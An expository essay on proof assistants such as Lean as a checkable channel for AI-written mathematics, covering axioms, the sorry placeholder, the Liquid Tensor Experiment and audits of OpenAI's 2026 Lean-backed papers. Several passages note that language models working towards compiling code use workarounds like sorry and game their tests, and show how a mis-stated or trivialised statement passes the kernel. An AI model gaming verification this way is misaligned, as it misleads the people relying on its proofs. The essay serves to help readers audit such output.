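# Formal, machine-checkable languages as an auditable channel between people and AI systems: what proof assistants show

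## What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematics, or claims about software, in a formal language, which has exact rules for which strings of symbols are well formed and which inferences are allowed. The user supplies definitions, a claim and a proof, and the program checks whether the proof establishes the claim. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are well-known examples. Mathematicians and computer scientists built these programs mainly to catch human mistakes, but AI has given them another use. AI systems now write arguments that readers could follow only with weeks of work, or not at all. Readers normally have to trust the writer of such an argument, but with a proof assistant they can run a check instead. This raises the more general question of whether the form of a message can make it checkable when the AI system that wrote it knows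 more than the reader.

Call a means of communication an *auditable channel* if it meets four requirements:

1. Its messages have a fixed meaning, which does not shift with the reader or the context.
2. A machine can check the messages.
3. The messages make claims that a person can read.
4. The reader does not need to trust the sender.

A chatbot's ordinary prose is readable, but its meaning depends on context, no program can check it reliably, and the reader must trust the source or redo the work. Compiled machine code has an exact meaning, but hardly anyone can read it. Proof assistants come much closer to meeting all four requirements, but only under certain conditions.

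### Proofs as expressions with a type

Programmers know types as labels that stop a program from adding a number to a name. In Lean every expression has a type: `3 : Nat` means that 3 is a natural number, and a function from natural numbers to natural numbers has the type `Nat → Nat`. Lean also treats a proposition (a claim that may be true or false) as a type, and a proof of it as an expression of that type. Logicians call this *propositions as types*. An expression `t` proves the claim `P` exactly when `t` has type `P`, so checking a proof means checking a type, which is routine calculation. Steps of logic become operations on functions. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and one uses it by applying it to a proof of A.

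Lean's tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, illustrates this with the fact that "A and B" implies "B and A". Spread over four lines, the proof looks like this:

```lean
theorem and_swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  have a : A := And.left h
  have b : B := And.right h
  And.intro b a
```

The first line names and states the theorem. `A` and `B` are arbitrary propositions, `h` is an assumed proof of `A ∧ B` (`∧` means "and"), and `B ∧ A`, after the last colon, is the claim to prove. The next line applies `And.left`, which takes a proof of an "and" statement and returns a proof of its left half, and names the result `a`. `And.right` does the same for the right half and yields `b`. On the last line, `And.intro` takes proofs of two claims and returns a proof of both joined by "and". Applying it to `b` and then `a` gives an expression of type `B ∧ A`, which matches the stated claim,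 so Lean accepts the theorem.

Suppose the writer ends with `And.intro a b` instead. Lean stops with a type error, because the statement requires a proof of `B` in the first position and `a` proves `A`. Comments around the code can't remove the error, however persuasive they are. The theorem is still true, though, and swapping `a` and `b` repairs the proof. If a claim is false, every attempt to prove it should fail. In an example from Lean's reference manual, an automatic procedure named `decide` tries to prove 1 ≠ 1, calculates that the claim is false, and stops with an error.

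People rarely write whole proofs in this explicit style. They use *tactics*, programs that search for a proof and build the expression, or they have an AI model do the work. In *Lean*, the notes of a lecture at MIT, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare this arrangement to certificates in cryptography, in which an untrusted party searches by any method and a small trusted program checks the result. In a proof assistant that program is the *kernel*, which accepts or rejects a finished proof. Lean's reference kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether the expression came from a mathematician or from a language model after many failed attempts.

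This division of labour works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. No algorithm can decide, for every claim, whether a proof of it exists. But Barendregt and Wiedijk point out in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that an algorithm can always decide whether a given text is a proof of a given claim, since the rules are few and each step either follows one of them or does not. The check is also fast in practice. Mathlib, the community's library of mathematics in Lean, held 266,437 theorems in March 2026. In late November 2026, Lean's official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib on Lean's Kernel Arena, a public site that tests and times proof checkers, and the fastest checker took about one minute.

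### What a passing check depends on

Someone who receives a checked theorem can skip the proof, even if it is a million lines long. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement p as equal; in the tutorial's words, proofs "carry no information beyond the fact that p is true". Somebody still has to read the statement, because the kernel checks only whether it has a valid proof. Lean's developers stress in the manual that what the theorem means is a separate question.

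The meaning of a statement depends on the definition of every term in it, and on the definitions behind those definitions. Mathlib had 127,144 of them in March 2026. Freer and Subramanian give a case where a reader who knows the mathematics, but not Mathlib's conventions, could go wrong. Mathlib's `deriv` stands for the derivative of a function at a point, and Mathlib gives it the value 0 wherever no derivative exists. One theorem then states, with no conditions at all, that the derivative of xᵖ is p·xᵖ⁻¹. Take p = ½, the square root, at x = 0. The curve is vertical there and has no derivative, so `deriv` returns 0. The formula on the other side contains 0 to the power −½, which Mathlib also sets to 0. The theorem therefore amounts to 0 = 0, which is correct, and someone who read `deriv` in the textbook sense would conclude that the curve is flat exactly where it is vertical. (Mathlib also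 has a version that carries the needed condition, that x is not 0 or p is at least 1.)

Then there are the axioms. An *axiom* is a statement that a system accepts without proof and on which later proofs may rest. Mathematics in Lean normally uses three:

- Two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- When one builds a new type by merging equivalent items, as in building the integers from pairs of natural numbers, equivalent items become equal.
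- One can choose an element from any type that has at least one.

Users can add axioms of their own, and Lean cannot check that these are true or even consistent with one another. Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the manual, shows how little it takes to ruin everything. Two lines modelled on its example are enough:

```lean
axiom oops : False
theorem three_eq_seven : 3 = 7 := False.elim oops
```

The kernel accepts this, and correctly so. From a contradiction any claim follows, and the user has postulated a contradiction.

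Lean's placeholder `sorry` relies on the same mechanism. A writer puts `sorry` where a proof should go and carries on, and Lean fills the hole with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which proves anything. This is useful while work is in progress but dangerous in a finished message, because Lean's editor shows check marks beside a theorem even when an earlier result it relies on still contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem, including those it inherits from other theorems. If only the three standard axioms appear, the proof has no such holes and no private assumptions.

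A check is thus relative to axioms, definitions, and the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for the check to mean what it appears to mean. How much protection a reader needs depends on who wrote the proof. Lean's developers consider the editor's check marks sufficient for everyday work among honest people. Against someone who may be trying to mislead, they recommend a tool called comparator. The reader writes the intended statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, passes it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves that exact statement. The developers group "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" with malicious ones. Freer and Subramanian reach a similar policy without assuming any intent to deceive, because a language model that works towards code that compiles will find workarounds, including `sorry`.

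Even then, readers must trust that Lean's logic is consistent, that the kernel implements it correctly, that comparator and its sandbox work, and that the person who wrote the trusted file wrote the right statement. A proof may also enlarge this trusted base. For example, the tactic `native_decide` runs compiled code that can be 10,000 times faster than calculation inside the kernel, but it requires trusting the whole compiler. `#print axioms` shows whether a proof uses it. People must establish *kernel soundness*, the property that a kernel never accepts a proof of a false statement, by inspection and testing, like any other property of software. A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 put kernel soundness in question.

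### From Leibniz to Lean

In the seventeenth century, Gottfried Leibniz hoped for a language so exact that people could settle disputes by calculating. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn remarks in *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* that Leibniz had no way to take the idea beyond simple details. De Bruijn began work on his own version, Automath, around 1967. In *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022) describe it as the first such system that worked. In the 1970s, L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated Edmund Landau's entire textbook on the foundations of analysis into Automath, and the computer checked all of it. Only 26 of more than a thousand lines introduced axioms or other undefined notions.

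De Bruijn answered the objection that programs have bugs too by pointing out that a checker only has to confirm that each step obeys one of a small number of rules. Even if the proof fills megabytes, the checker can be short enough for a logician to read, and a sceptic can write another one. Barendregt and Wiedijk turned this into the *de Bruijn criterion*, which a proof assistant meets if a small independent program can check its proofs. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* reaches the same requirement from computer security, where the recipient distrusts whoever supplied the proof and a bug in the checker is therefore a security hole. De Bruijn doubted that an absolute guarantee was possible, because the result also depends on the hardware, operating system and compiler. He still thought computers were better than people at mechanical checking in every respect.

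A system must store its proofs in full to satisfy the criterion, which was difficult in 1972. Robin Milner was building a proof assistant called LCF at Stanford, on a machine that had little more than one megabyte of addressable memory and was shared by dozens of researchers. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes how Milner avoided storing proofs in the next version, Edinburgh LCF. The system performed each step of a proof and then discarded it, keeping only the theorem. To stop faulty code from creating theorems without proof, Milner made "theorem" a protected data type. Only the rules of the logic can produce a value of this type, and the programming language enforces this restriction on all other code. The proof assistant Isabelle descends from this design.

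Both designs confine trust to a small kernel. The choice between them may hardly matter to ordinary users, but it matters more when the proof comes from a stranger or an AI system. With a stored proof, the reader can run any checker on it, including one written for the purpose. An LCF-style system provides no stored proof, so the reader has to rerun the proof script in the same proof assistant and trust its kernel. Paulson, who created Isabelle, disputes that this makes the LCF design inferior. He argues for proofs that people can read, a further safeguard that neither design supplies. A readable proof can persuade someone who distrusts all software. It can also expose a wrong definition, because the steps will not follow the expected line of reasoning.

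Automath led to Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet's Calculus of Constructions, which led to Coq. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013, works on closely related principles. It keeps full proofs, and programmers have written independent checkers for them. The Kernel Arena lists about three dozen checkers, in languages from Rust to COBOL, and runs them on valid proofs and on 97 invalid ones. The official kernel rejected all 97, while some others accepted between one and six. That is a good reason not to rely on an arbitrary checker. But separately written programs often have different errors, so a disagreement can expose a bug that neither kernel would reveal alone, as Lean's developers (2026) observe in a presentation. According to Lean's package page for Comparator, that tool can now run a second kernel, nanoda, alongside the official one.

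De Moura had earlier created Z3, an *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver*. An SMT solver takes logical formulas about numbers, truth values and the like, and checks automatically whether they can all be true together. To prove that every whole number above 2 has a square above 4, a user asks the solver whether any whole number above 2 has a square of at most 4. If the solver finds that no such number exists, the claim holds. If the claim were false, the solver could return a counterexample. The user doesn't have to write a proof, but solvers suit a much narrower range of claims than Lean does, and they sometimes return "unknown". A verdict without a proof is also only as reliable as the large search program that produced it. Some solvers, including cvc5 and veriT, can write out a proof that Isabelle can replay through its own kernel, so the reader doesn't have to trust the solver.

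### Translating prose into formal text

For decades the main obstacle to formal proof was labour. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a full working week. AI models now do much of this work. Freer and Subramanian report that in February 2026 a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions merged an AI-written contribution of over 50,000 lines with no `sorry`. Translation by an AI from ordinary language into a formal language is called *autoformalization*. A *faithful translation* is a formal text that means what the ordinary-language text means. Readers can again end up depending on the writer to ensure that the translation is faithful.

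*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) separates two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the easier task, someone has already translated the theorem's statement correctly, and the AI has to turn a prose proof into a Lean proof that compiles. In the harder one, the AI has to translate a whole text, including its definitions, statements and arguments, without changing the content. Success at the easier task shows that the theorem is true, but not that the prose proof was right. For example, Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x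 + 1), and returned a valid proof, which could mislead a reader into thinking the original argument was right. Bastounis and colleagues also report mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which no algorithm can solve. No translator can therefore be right about every possible text, though the proof does not establish how often translators go wrong on the texts people actually write.

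Errors in the statement are more serious, because the reader relies on it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares three Lean versions of the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum" (for sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded). The faithful version requires the set to contain at least one point. The second omits that requirement and is false, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum. The third changes the order of "for every" and "there exists", so it states only that for each point y, the function's value at some point x is at least as large as its value at y. This is trivially true, because x can be y. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. Someone trying to prove the second version would probably discover the missing requirement, since no proof exists. The third is more dangerous, because it has an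 easy proof that the kernel would accept. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of a leading system's translations changed the meaning.

Lean cannot certify that a translation is faithful to the original, and *Beyond Compilation* (2026) measures how far successful compilation overstates faithfulness. It counts a translation as faithful if it compiles and two language models from different families both judge that it matches the original. This test agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of audited cases. For an AI agent with access to Lean, the share of output that compiled was 29.5 percentage points higher than the share that passed the test, and human reviewers confirmed 23.8 of those points as real translation errors. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the agent's improvement in compiling, but nearly half of that improvement was output that compiled but failed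 the faithfulness test. Two of the models in the study did better. A review by other AI models classed only 4 of their 54 rejected translations as real errors and attributed most of the rest to mistakes by the judges, so faithfulness seems to be improving.

Freer and Subramanian recommend reviewing definitions and statements separately from proofs, proving a few simple consequences to see whether the definitions behave as expected, and having someone other than the author read the formal statement before anyone starts work on a proof. In mathematics, that reader can compare the statement with agreed meanings, such as the standard definition of "compact". Paulson expects more trouble when the subject is the real world, because a formal definition never exactly fits the thing it describes. He finds that computer security researchers have often formalized models and protocols in a dubious way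 that favours the result they wanted, whether a proof of correctness or the discovery of a spurious attack.

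## The Liquid Tensor Experiment: mathematicians checking an argument none of them fully held

In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which ran from December 2020 to July 2022, about fifteen mathematicians used Lean to check a proof that its own author, Peter Scholze, did not fully trust. The contributors had to rely on an argument that none of them could hold in mind as a whole, and they used a formal language to pass pieces of it to one another. People face the same basic problem when an AI system gives them a proof, but the experiment was an easier case because people wrote the formal text themselves and nobody was trying to mislead anyone.

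### The theorem and the doubt

Scholze (University of Bonn) and Dustin Clausen (University of Copenhagen) want to replace topological spaces, the usual framework for continuity, with objects they call condensed sets. The proposal works only if condensed sets can also support real functional analysis (the study of infinite-dimensional spaces, such as spaces of functions), which depends on one theorem. The theorem is that certain groups, written Ext¹, Ext² and so on, are all zero. Ext¹ describes the ways to build a larger object out of two given ones. If it is zero, the only way is to put the two side by side.

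According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021), Scholze worked out the proof in his head during one week of July 2019. He pushed to finish it that Friday because he doubted he could rebuild it after the weekend, and he wrote it down only in November. A year later, in *Liquid tensor experiment* (2020), he challenged users of proof assistants to formalize it. He thought the theorem was so important to the foundations of the subject that being 99.9% sure was not enough.

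His doubts had much to do with how mathematicians normally check each other's work. As far as he knew, nobody else had dared to look at the details, and study groups around the world had stopped just short of this proof. Others would use the theorem as a black box, so a mistake could survive unnoticed. Some top mathematicians had also once accepted his proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture, a problem in arithmetic geometry, before a fatal mistake was found. The new argument was delicate because it requires a series of constants chosen in exactly the right order, and its core repeats the form "for every … there exists …" three times.

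Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg, agreed to lead the work, but he worried that after two years of effort other mathematicians would say they already knew the theorem because Scholze had proved it. He therefore asked Scholze to say publicly that checking the proof was important. Lean accepted the part Scholze had been least sure of on 29 May 2021, and the full theorem on 14 July 2022. The code came to 90,967 lines, with 3,400 lemmas and 2,360 definitions, according to a count that Ben Toner, who helped with the technical side, posted under Commelin's draft announcement, *blogpost* (2022).

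The proof was right, with minor corrections. Scholze, quoted in *Verified Collaboration* (de Moura, 2025), said one of them fixed precisely the kind of oversight he had been worried about. He added that the argument might have collapsed if a step had needed constants very different from the ones he had claimed. The team also simplified the proof. Scholze had used an elaborate construction called a Breen–Deligne resolution. According to *Breaking the one-mind-barrier* (Commelin, 2022), the team wrote down the properties they wanted from it and then found an easier object that behaved similarly. They did this without fully understanding the argument. Commelin's own attempts to understand the proof on paper had all "failed dramatically", and de Moura reports that Commelin could see only two steps ahead.

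### Passing pieces between people

The team worked from a *blueprint*, a document in ordinary mathematical prose whose definitions and lemmas link to their counterparts in Lean. Scholze's *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2023) grew out of his lecture notes, which Commelin and Patrick Massot edited and expanded. Massot also wrote the blueprint software, which draws a dependency graph showing which results rely on which others and which still need a proof. Commelin posted open tasks on the Lean community's discussion board, and people took those that suited them. For example, Bhavik Mehta, a Cambridge graduate student with a background in combinatorial geometry, spent a week on a statement called Gordan's lemma. Scholze was on the same board to answer questions.

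Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, describe how people could prove such pieces without knowing the rest. One of their main tools was the placeholder `sorry`, which is dangerous in a finished proof but lets everyone else use a lemma as soon as someone has stated it. Commelin and Topaz call the missing proof "mathematical debt", and Lean tracks it until someone supplies the proof.

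Contributors can postpone definitions in the same way. If the project needs Ext before anyone has defined it, a contributor specifies the types of its inputs and outputs, puts `sorry` in place of the definition, and lists some properties that Ext must have. Other people then have to argue from those properties, because they have nothing else to use. At one point the team had to extend Ext to a more general kind of object. Lean flags every proof that such a change breaks, and proofs that use only the listed properties should still work.

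Prose papers are much worse than Lean at stating exactly what a lemma assumes and proves. Commelin and Topaz point out that authors often cite the proof of a lemma instead of its statement, because the proof shows something stronger. Authors also leave out assumptions that everyone in their field shares, such as that all rings are commutative. Even the meanings of standard words change. In Hassler Whitney's book on geometric integration, a "smooth" function needs only one continuous derivative, whereas most mathematicians today would expect infinitely many. A lemma in Lean has exactly the conditions in its statement, so whoever receives it does not need to ask what its author had in mind or whether the author was careful. Lean therefore came close to being an auditable channel among the contributors.

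### Showing outsiders that the definitions are right

Readers outside the project had less evidence that the final Lean statement matched Scholze's challenge. It ends with `∀ i > 0, Ext i (ℳ_{p'} S) V ≅ 0`, which looks very much like the formula in the challenge, but it rests on several thousand definitions, most of them from Mathlib. If somebody had defined `Ext` as 0, maliciously or through a subtle mistake, the statement would be true but worthless.

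The team dealt with this by adding a folder of examples, which the Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* goes through file by file. Each of the five files takes one object from the main statement and proves a few short facts that a mathematician would expect of it. One fact is that Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is ℤ/n, where ℤ/n is arithmetic on a clock with n hours. When n = 2, Ext¹ should have two elements, because two copies of ℤ/2 can form a group of four elements in two ways, one that behaves like a pair of on-off switches and one that behaves like a clock with four hours. If the definition of `Ext` always gave 0, no proof of this example could exist.

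Commelin and Topaz compare the method to the saying that whatever looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. The strength of the evidence varies by object. For the real numbers, it is about as strong as it could be. The team proved that Lean's reals form an ordered field with no gaps and that any other such field is an exact copy of them, which rules out a wrong definition. The Ext example rules out the zero definition and many others, but a wrong definition could still agree with the right one on the groups it uses.

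Commelin and Topaz also take some reassurance from the fact that mathematicians wrote the definitions. An honest mathematician defines an object with a mental picture of it, so a slip that trivializes the theorem is rare. This reassurance is weaker for an AI system trained to produce proofs that pass. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, El Louadi (2026) measured how much of that material a person has to read. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements only 55.6 kilobytes, but the statements contained 218 of OpenAI's own definitions in place of ones the community had already vetted. A reader who wanted the same assurance as in Scholze's case would need duck tests for those definitions too.

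### Can people read formal proofs?

In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura (2026) argues that formal mathematics is easier to read than to write, and easier to read than LaTeX, the format mathematicians use to typeset their papers. He reasons that readers can click on any term to see its definition and type, and an AI model can explain the proof to them.

This seems right about looking things up. A reader who meets an unfamiliar term in a paper may have to search the literature and guess which convention the author follows, while a reader in Lean can click through to the definition. The project is weaker evidence for de Moura when it comes to following an argument. The team needed a prose blueprint to organize the work, and it wrote the examples for mathematicians with hardly any experience of Lean. Commelin mentions that some intermediate statements contain invisible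 characters, which trigger automatic procedures without cluttering the line on screen. De Moura concedes that when AI generates more than 200,000 lines of formal mathematics, people need tools to understand what it has built. Lean's developers are working on a new generation of blueprints for that purpose.

In *The design of mathematical language*, Avigad (2023) suggests why an exact text can be hard to follow. He argues that formal systems specify both too much and too little compared with the language mathematicians use.

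Formalizations specify too much because the same textbook could be formalized in set theory or in any of several type theories, and the details of that choice are not part of the mathematics. For example, the condensed abelian groups in Scholze's theorem are written in Lean as `Condensed.{0} Ab.{1}`. The numbers in braces place collections in a hierarchy of sizes. Lean's type theory requires them, whereas Clausen and Scholze handle the same difficulty in set theory by limiting how large certain sets may be. A reader of the Lean version therefore has to learn about a device that the original theory doesn't use.

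Formal systems specify too little because their rules do not settle which definitions are good or which of the many valid next steps deserve attention. Ordinary mathematical writing gives information when the reader needs it and leaves it out when it would distract. Lean's kernel checks a routine proof that some number is positive in the same way as the idea that makes the whole proof work. In Scholze's case, the blueprint supplied the missing emphasis. Commelin and Topaz see this division between explanation and formal proof as an advantage, since readers who are satisfied with the definitions can decide for themselves how far to go into the proofs, though it depends on someone having written a good explanation.

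### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

Some critics doubt that a mechanical check is enough to establish a theorem. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading it, criticizing it, taking it apart, generalizing it and absorbing it into their work. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton repeat the argument against the 722 AI-written papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. They write that this process depends on human attention, and that a flood of proofs nobody has digested will overwhelm it.

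The social process that DeMillo and Lipton value had hardly been applied to Scholze's theorem before the Lean project began. No one had read the details, and Commelin expected people to accept the result on its author's reputation. The same process had also missed, at least for a time, a flaw in Scholze's proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture. But the Liquid Tensor Experiment was itself a social process of this kind, in which people took the argument apart, questioned its author and found a simpler route. Much of that is lost when an AI system writes both the proof and the Lean code. Taylor (2026) describes the same difference from a user's perspective in *Lean for the working mathematician*. For Taylor, formalization done by people to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem, while having AI models formalize papers is a way to check quickly that a result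 is correct.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montréal, goes further in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but says this is "basically an appeal to authority". He starts from Descartes's rule of accepting nothing until one is entirely convinced of it, and adds the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every step. Lean mechanizes the sceptic, which Friedman finds an unsatisfying substitute for human scepticism because doubting a claim is also how people come to understand it. A reader who learns only that Lean accepted a proof has not gone through that process. Friedman borrows an illustration of it from the mathematician David Bessis: anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will fail, and by failing will see why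 two is the limit.

The blogger sunshowers (2026), in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, sees the purpose of a formal system as separating the validity of a result from anyone's understanding of it. Historically, mathematicians tied the two together, but they no longer have to if the logic is sound and the software implements it correctly.

The two positions are closer than they look, since Friedman believes the checked results and only denies that he *knows* them. But his standard for knowledge is so demanding that Commelin might not know the theorem whose verification he led, and few mathematicians would know most of the published results they cite. It is more useful to compare trusting a kernel with trusting an expert or a journal's referee. A doubter can run the kernel again, read its code or write another one, but can do none of this with a referee's judgement. Friedman's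 charge is stronger for the definitions, because most readers will defer to whoever examined them.

How much people need to understand a result depends on what they want it for. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) recounts a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao in which an AI system has designed a cancer treatment. The treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, but no human understands how the AI found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be with taking it, and critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would welcome it. A mathematician who only wants to apply Scholze's theorem can similarly rely on the machine check without understanding the proof.

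Scholze's proof handles the real numbers indirectly, through series with whole-number coefficients. As a number theorist he found this reasonable, but he wondered whether his own prejudices had guided him. So in the challenge he also asked whether a direct proof exists and whether his argument is related to anything already known in functional analysis. Checking the proof in Lean does not answer either question.

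## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and its 722 papers: does the formal text say what the prose says?

The Liquid Tensor Experiment's contributors wrote the Lean code themselves and could ask Scholze what he meant. Readers of the proofs that OpenAI published in September and October 2026 had neither advantage. AI systems wrote both the prose and the Lean code, faster than mathematicians could read them. Lean had checked the code, but people followed the argument in the prose, so Lean's check supported what they read only if the two matched.

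### The two releases

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time, and since 2000 the question has carried a prize of $1 million. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, both in prose and in Lean. According to OpenAI's timings, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and the model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

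On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release, with Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and a promise of more. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 OpenAI had given its model. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier research. They note that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

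### Buzzard's four questions

Some readers assumed that any paper with Lean code must be right. Others pointed to a recent bug in Lean's kernel and to the tendency of AI models to game their tests, and concluded that the Lean code told them very little. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, finds both views too simple. His post, Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), recommends four questions to anyone who receives Lean code, especially from an AI system:

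1. Does the formal statement match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Which axioms does the proof use?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

When Buzzard wrote on 12 November, nobody had answered all four questions for many of OpenAI's papers, though he knew of no reason to expect failures. OpenAI had retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none had Lean code.

Software can answer the questions about axioms and kernels once the code compiles. The reader gives the tool comparator a list of permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones, and one command now reruns a proof through four additional kernels, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Comparing the formal statement with the paper takes a person who can read both. Buzzard illustrates the difficulty with a short piece of Lean, equivalent to this:

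```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The formal statement is false, even though the code looks like a direct transcription, because Lean's natural numbers, `ℕ`, start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code still compiles, and people discover the mistake only when they try to prove the statement and fail.

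A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse, as with the reordered sentence about compact sets. If the code excluded 0 but also required n to be a multiple of 4, Lean would accept Fermat's seventeenth-century proof of that case as a proof of `FermatsLastTheorem`.

The most common known mismatch in OpenAI's October release was simpler than either of these. Buzzard's Xena Project post counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a commutative algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in its own right. The pseudonymous mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the paper on the homotopy hypothesis is another such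 case, and quotes Buzzard's count in support. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before finishing some of the formalizations. Still, someone who reads that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily conclude that Lean has checked the result in the title. Because nothing is wrong with the code, compiling it, listing its axioms and running more kernels would not correct that impression.

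The same thing can happen on a small scale, with no AI company involved. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind that website's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files. The most common fault was overstatement in the prose, where 13 statements went beyond what the files prove. Two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, and eight theorems used an axiom that the pages had not listed. That axiom was one of the standard three, and it had appeared without any change to the files. In one case, Lean 4.36 uses a different library proof of a routine fact than Lean 4.35 did, and the new proof relies on the axiom of choice. A list of axioms is therefore only valid for a particular version of Lean and its libraries.

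### Long proofs and long statements

Even compiling the code can be hard. On 4 September Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had written in 11 days. Hales (2026) gives its length as 13 million lines in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Mathlib, the work of more than 700 people, has 2.5 million. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres in three dimensions, has about 500,000 lines and took about 20 years of human labour.

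Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof. He put it in a sandbox in case the code did something harmful, but his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there. A reader who did not want to rely on Anthropic's hardware could rent a similar machine elsewhere, which would cost money but require no mathematical skill.

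A long formal statement is a bigger obstacle than a long proof, because a person has to read the statement. Its length depends mostly on what Mathlib already contains. One of OpenAI's October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement is nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging the statement.

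The Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, is at the opposite extreme. Someone has proposed adding it to Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean. The proposal needs over 10,000 lines just to state the conjecture, on top of Mathlib, which still lacks several of the necessary concepts.

The classification of finite simple groups is an intermediate case. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem sorts them into some infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom has produced a Lean proof. The file with the formal statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks that by far the strongest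 evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

A valid proof is some evidence that the definitions are right, although this sounds circular. If Tau Ceti had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and have no proof, just like Buzzard's version of Fermat. But this argument only rules out lists that are too short. If one of the families were defined too loosely, the theorem would be easier to prove, and a valid proof would be no evidence against the mistake. Somebody has to look for such errors directly, for example with tests like the ones the Liquid Tensor team wrote for its definitions.

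Companies can make the reading easier by indexing the main formal statements, as OpenAI did for its August results, with the file and axioms for each. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader checking the translation therefore has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. But those statements rely on 218 new definitions, by El Louadi's count, so the job is larger than that comparison suggests. OpenAI's index gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI systems had done the checking so far.

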